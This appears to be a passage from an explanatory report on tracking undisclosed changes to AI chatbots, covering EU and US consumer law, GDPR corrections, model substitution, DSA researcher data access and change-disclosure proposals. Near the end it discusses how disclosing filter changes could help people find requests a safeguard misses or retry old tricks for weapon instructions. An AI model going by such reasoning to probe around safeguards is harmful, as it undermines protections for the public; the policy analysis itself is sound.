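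The monitor cannot prove from the checks alone that the company gave no notice, so it should also keep the account's emails, pop-up messages and release notes. A dated copy of the sales page is just as important, since it shows that the plan included editing. In the United States, a copy made after the company removed the editor could be the main evidence, because a page that still advertised the editor would support a claim of deception.

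Subscribers can complain to the company, a national consumer authority or a consumer organization, and some organizations can sue on behalf of a group. The person running the monitor may have no claim of their own but can supply the evidence.

### A free feature stops

The rules are much weaker for services such as Grokipedia's correction queue. A contributor with an account might have a contract covered by the Digital Content Directive, but the right to end a free contract would help them very little. The ban on hiding harmful updates might not apply, because a queue can stop without an update.

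A better argument is that the site kept inviting suggestions and labelling them "in review" when no person or system was reviewing them. That could be misleading under European or American law, but a regulator would have to connect it to people's decisions as consumers. Contributors did lose time, but a regulator would probably give priority to cases in which people had lost money. The monitor's submission records, with screenshots of the form and the label, would show what the site told contributors and for how long.

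People have a stronger right when the error is in their own biography. The GDPR lets people in the EU ask an organization to correct inaccurate personal data, and the organization normally has to respond within a month, even if it has closed its correction form. A publisher may be able to rely on exceptions for freedom of expression, but it still has to answer the request. If it doesn't, the person can complain to a data protection authority and needs only a copy of the page, the request and its date.

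### A different model under the same name

If a provider keeps a model's name but starts serving a smaller model, it must clearly inform consumers in the EU who have a subscription. Their right to end the contract depends on whether the service has become noticeably worse. A shift in log probabilities is nearly useless as evidence of this, because it shows only that the models differ. A record of completed tasks or correct answers would be more persuasive if it had enough repeats to rule out chance.

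Business customers must rely mainly on their contracts and on ordinary rules against misrepresentation. A dated model name is a fairly specific promise, while a name such as "latest" suggests that the model will change. If the named model has public weights, the customer can run a copy and compare its answers with the provider's, as Gao and colleagues did with Meta's Llama models. The customer would still have to rule out legitimate differences in settings and hardware as the cause of any mismatch.

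The AI Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. They could argue that the documentation the provider gave them no longer described the model they were receiving. This route is less useful to chatbot users, who have no right to that documentation. SB 53 might require a new report if the provider switched to a new frontier model, but probably not if it switched to an older one that already had a report.

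### Researchers' right to data

The DSA gives researchers two routes to information held by very large platforms and search engines. Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible in a service's interface, and researchers at non-profit organizations can use this route. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. Article 40(4) covers internal data but is open only to researchers who work at research organizations and have been vetted by a national regulator.

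Both routes are limited to research on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. They would easily cover a study of how a chatbot's answers about voting change, but probably not a check on whether it can still turn a red circle blue.

ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to receive this status in its own right on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives ChatGPT until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, so researchers could not yet rely on them in late 2026. Grok was already partly covered because its public replies appear as posts on X, which the Commission designated in 2023.

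The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but commentators disagree about how much of the product the designation covers. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) argues that it covers the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not appear to separate the two. They suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The company's risk reports would then cover chat, but not every chat answer would become public data.

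Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) explains that Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers collect or scrape what platforms show to users. No court has decided whether this right covers ChatGPT's answers. Anyone can see a post on X, but ChatGPT writes each answer for the person who asked. An answer given to a visitor who has not logged in is easier to call publicly accessible than one from a paid account with a memory. If the right does cover ChatGPT's answers, a qualified researcher would have a good argument against a contractual ban on automated collection.

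The second route could provide information that no probe can, such as the dates on which a company changed its system prompt or filters. The company has 15 days to object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites. With a similar request to OpenAI, researchers could test whether changes in ChatGPT's citations match changes the company recorded internally.

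Experience with social media gives reason to doubt that access rules work well in practice. Researchers who want public data normally have to apply to the company itself, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome and left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Two months later it fined X €120 million on three grounds, one of which was researchers' access to data, according to Verfassungsblog.

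The fine shows that the Commission will enforce the right, but it came more than two years after X's obligations began. A delay that long would be worse for research on chatbots than for research on social media, because old posts may still be on the platform when researchers get access, but a chatbot's past answers usually won't be available.

Researchers who work with a company can still publish results that depend on a temporary version of its product. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) cites a later independent analysis of a study that Meta carried out during the 2020 American election with about two dozen prominent academics, who had unusual access to internal data. During the experiment, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's news feed, which made its ordinary algorithm look better at limiting misinformation than it was.

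Metaxa and Engler conclude from the social media era that researchers cannot rely on companies to supply the necessary data, and the evidence supports this. Legal access would be valuable, but monitors would still need to keep their own records.

### Should companies announce every change?

Voluntary disclosure has not been improving. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from a harder test, because the researchers changed the questions and the set of companies. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, which suggests that the low scorers could disclose far more than they do.

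Some companies already publish information that helps outsiders track changes. Anthropic posts dated versions of the main system prompts for its Claude apps. In 2023 OpenAI added a field called a system fingerprint to its API responses to identify the configuration that produced each answer. Neither disclosure covers the whole product or shows users which dated version of a model a chatbot is running.

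A fuller record of changes would most help people who depend on stable behaviour. A researcher could tell whether two results came from the same version, and a programmer whose software failed could check for a change before spending a day debugging their own code. Dated logs from every provider would also help outside monitors. Chauvin's group could have used them to check all its alarms on commercial APIs and measure how many real changes its tests missed.

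Companies could disclose changes by attaching a short version code to each answer and changing the code whenever the model, system prompt, filters or routing rules changed. Most users would never look at it, but a monitor could store it automatically with every result. Companies could reasonably object to sending users a notice of every change, because they change products constantly and many of the changes are experiments on a small share of users. A company that made ten changes a day would send 3,650 notices a year, and users would soon stop reading them.

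Security is a harder problem, because a detailed entry about a new filter could help people find requests that it misses. Anthropic hid its restriction in Claude Fable 5 for a similar reason. Software companies face the same difficulty with security patches, and they often announce a patch before explaining the flaw it fixes. An AI company could likewise record the date and general purpose of a filter change immediately and publish the details later.

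Even if a company discloses only the date of a change, someone trying to get instructions for a weapon might see the new label and try all their old tricks again. The disclosure gives them little advantage when a filter refuses openly, because they would discover the refusal anyway. The advantage is larger when a safeguard works invisibly, and delaying disclosure by some weeks may be justified for a few of these safeguards. An indefinite exception would be too easy to abuse, since a company could describe almost any unpopular restriction as a security measure.

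A company can also label only the changes it knows about, so a label would not have marked the start of Anthropic's faults of August 2025 or an employee's unauthorized edit to a prompt. Outsiders would still have to test for both, but labels would make their results easier to interpret. If answers change on the day a new label appears, outsiders can investigate the labeled change first, and if answers change without a new label, they can ask the company to explain that specific discrepancy.
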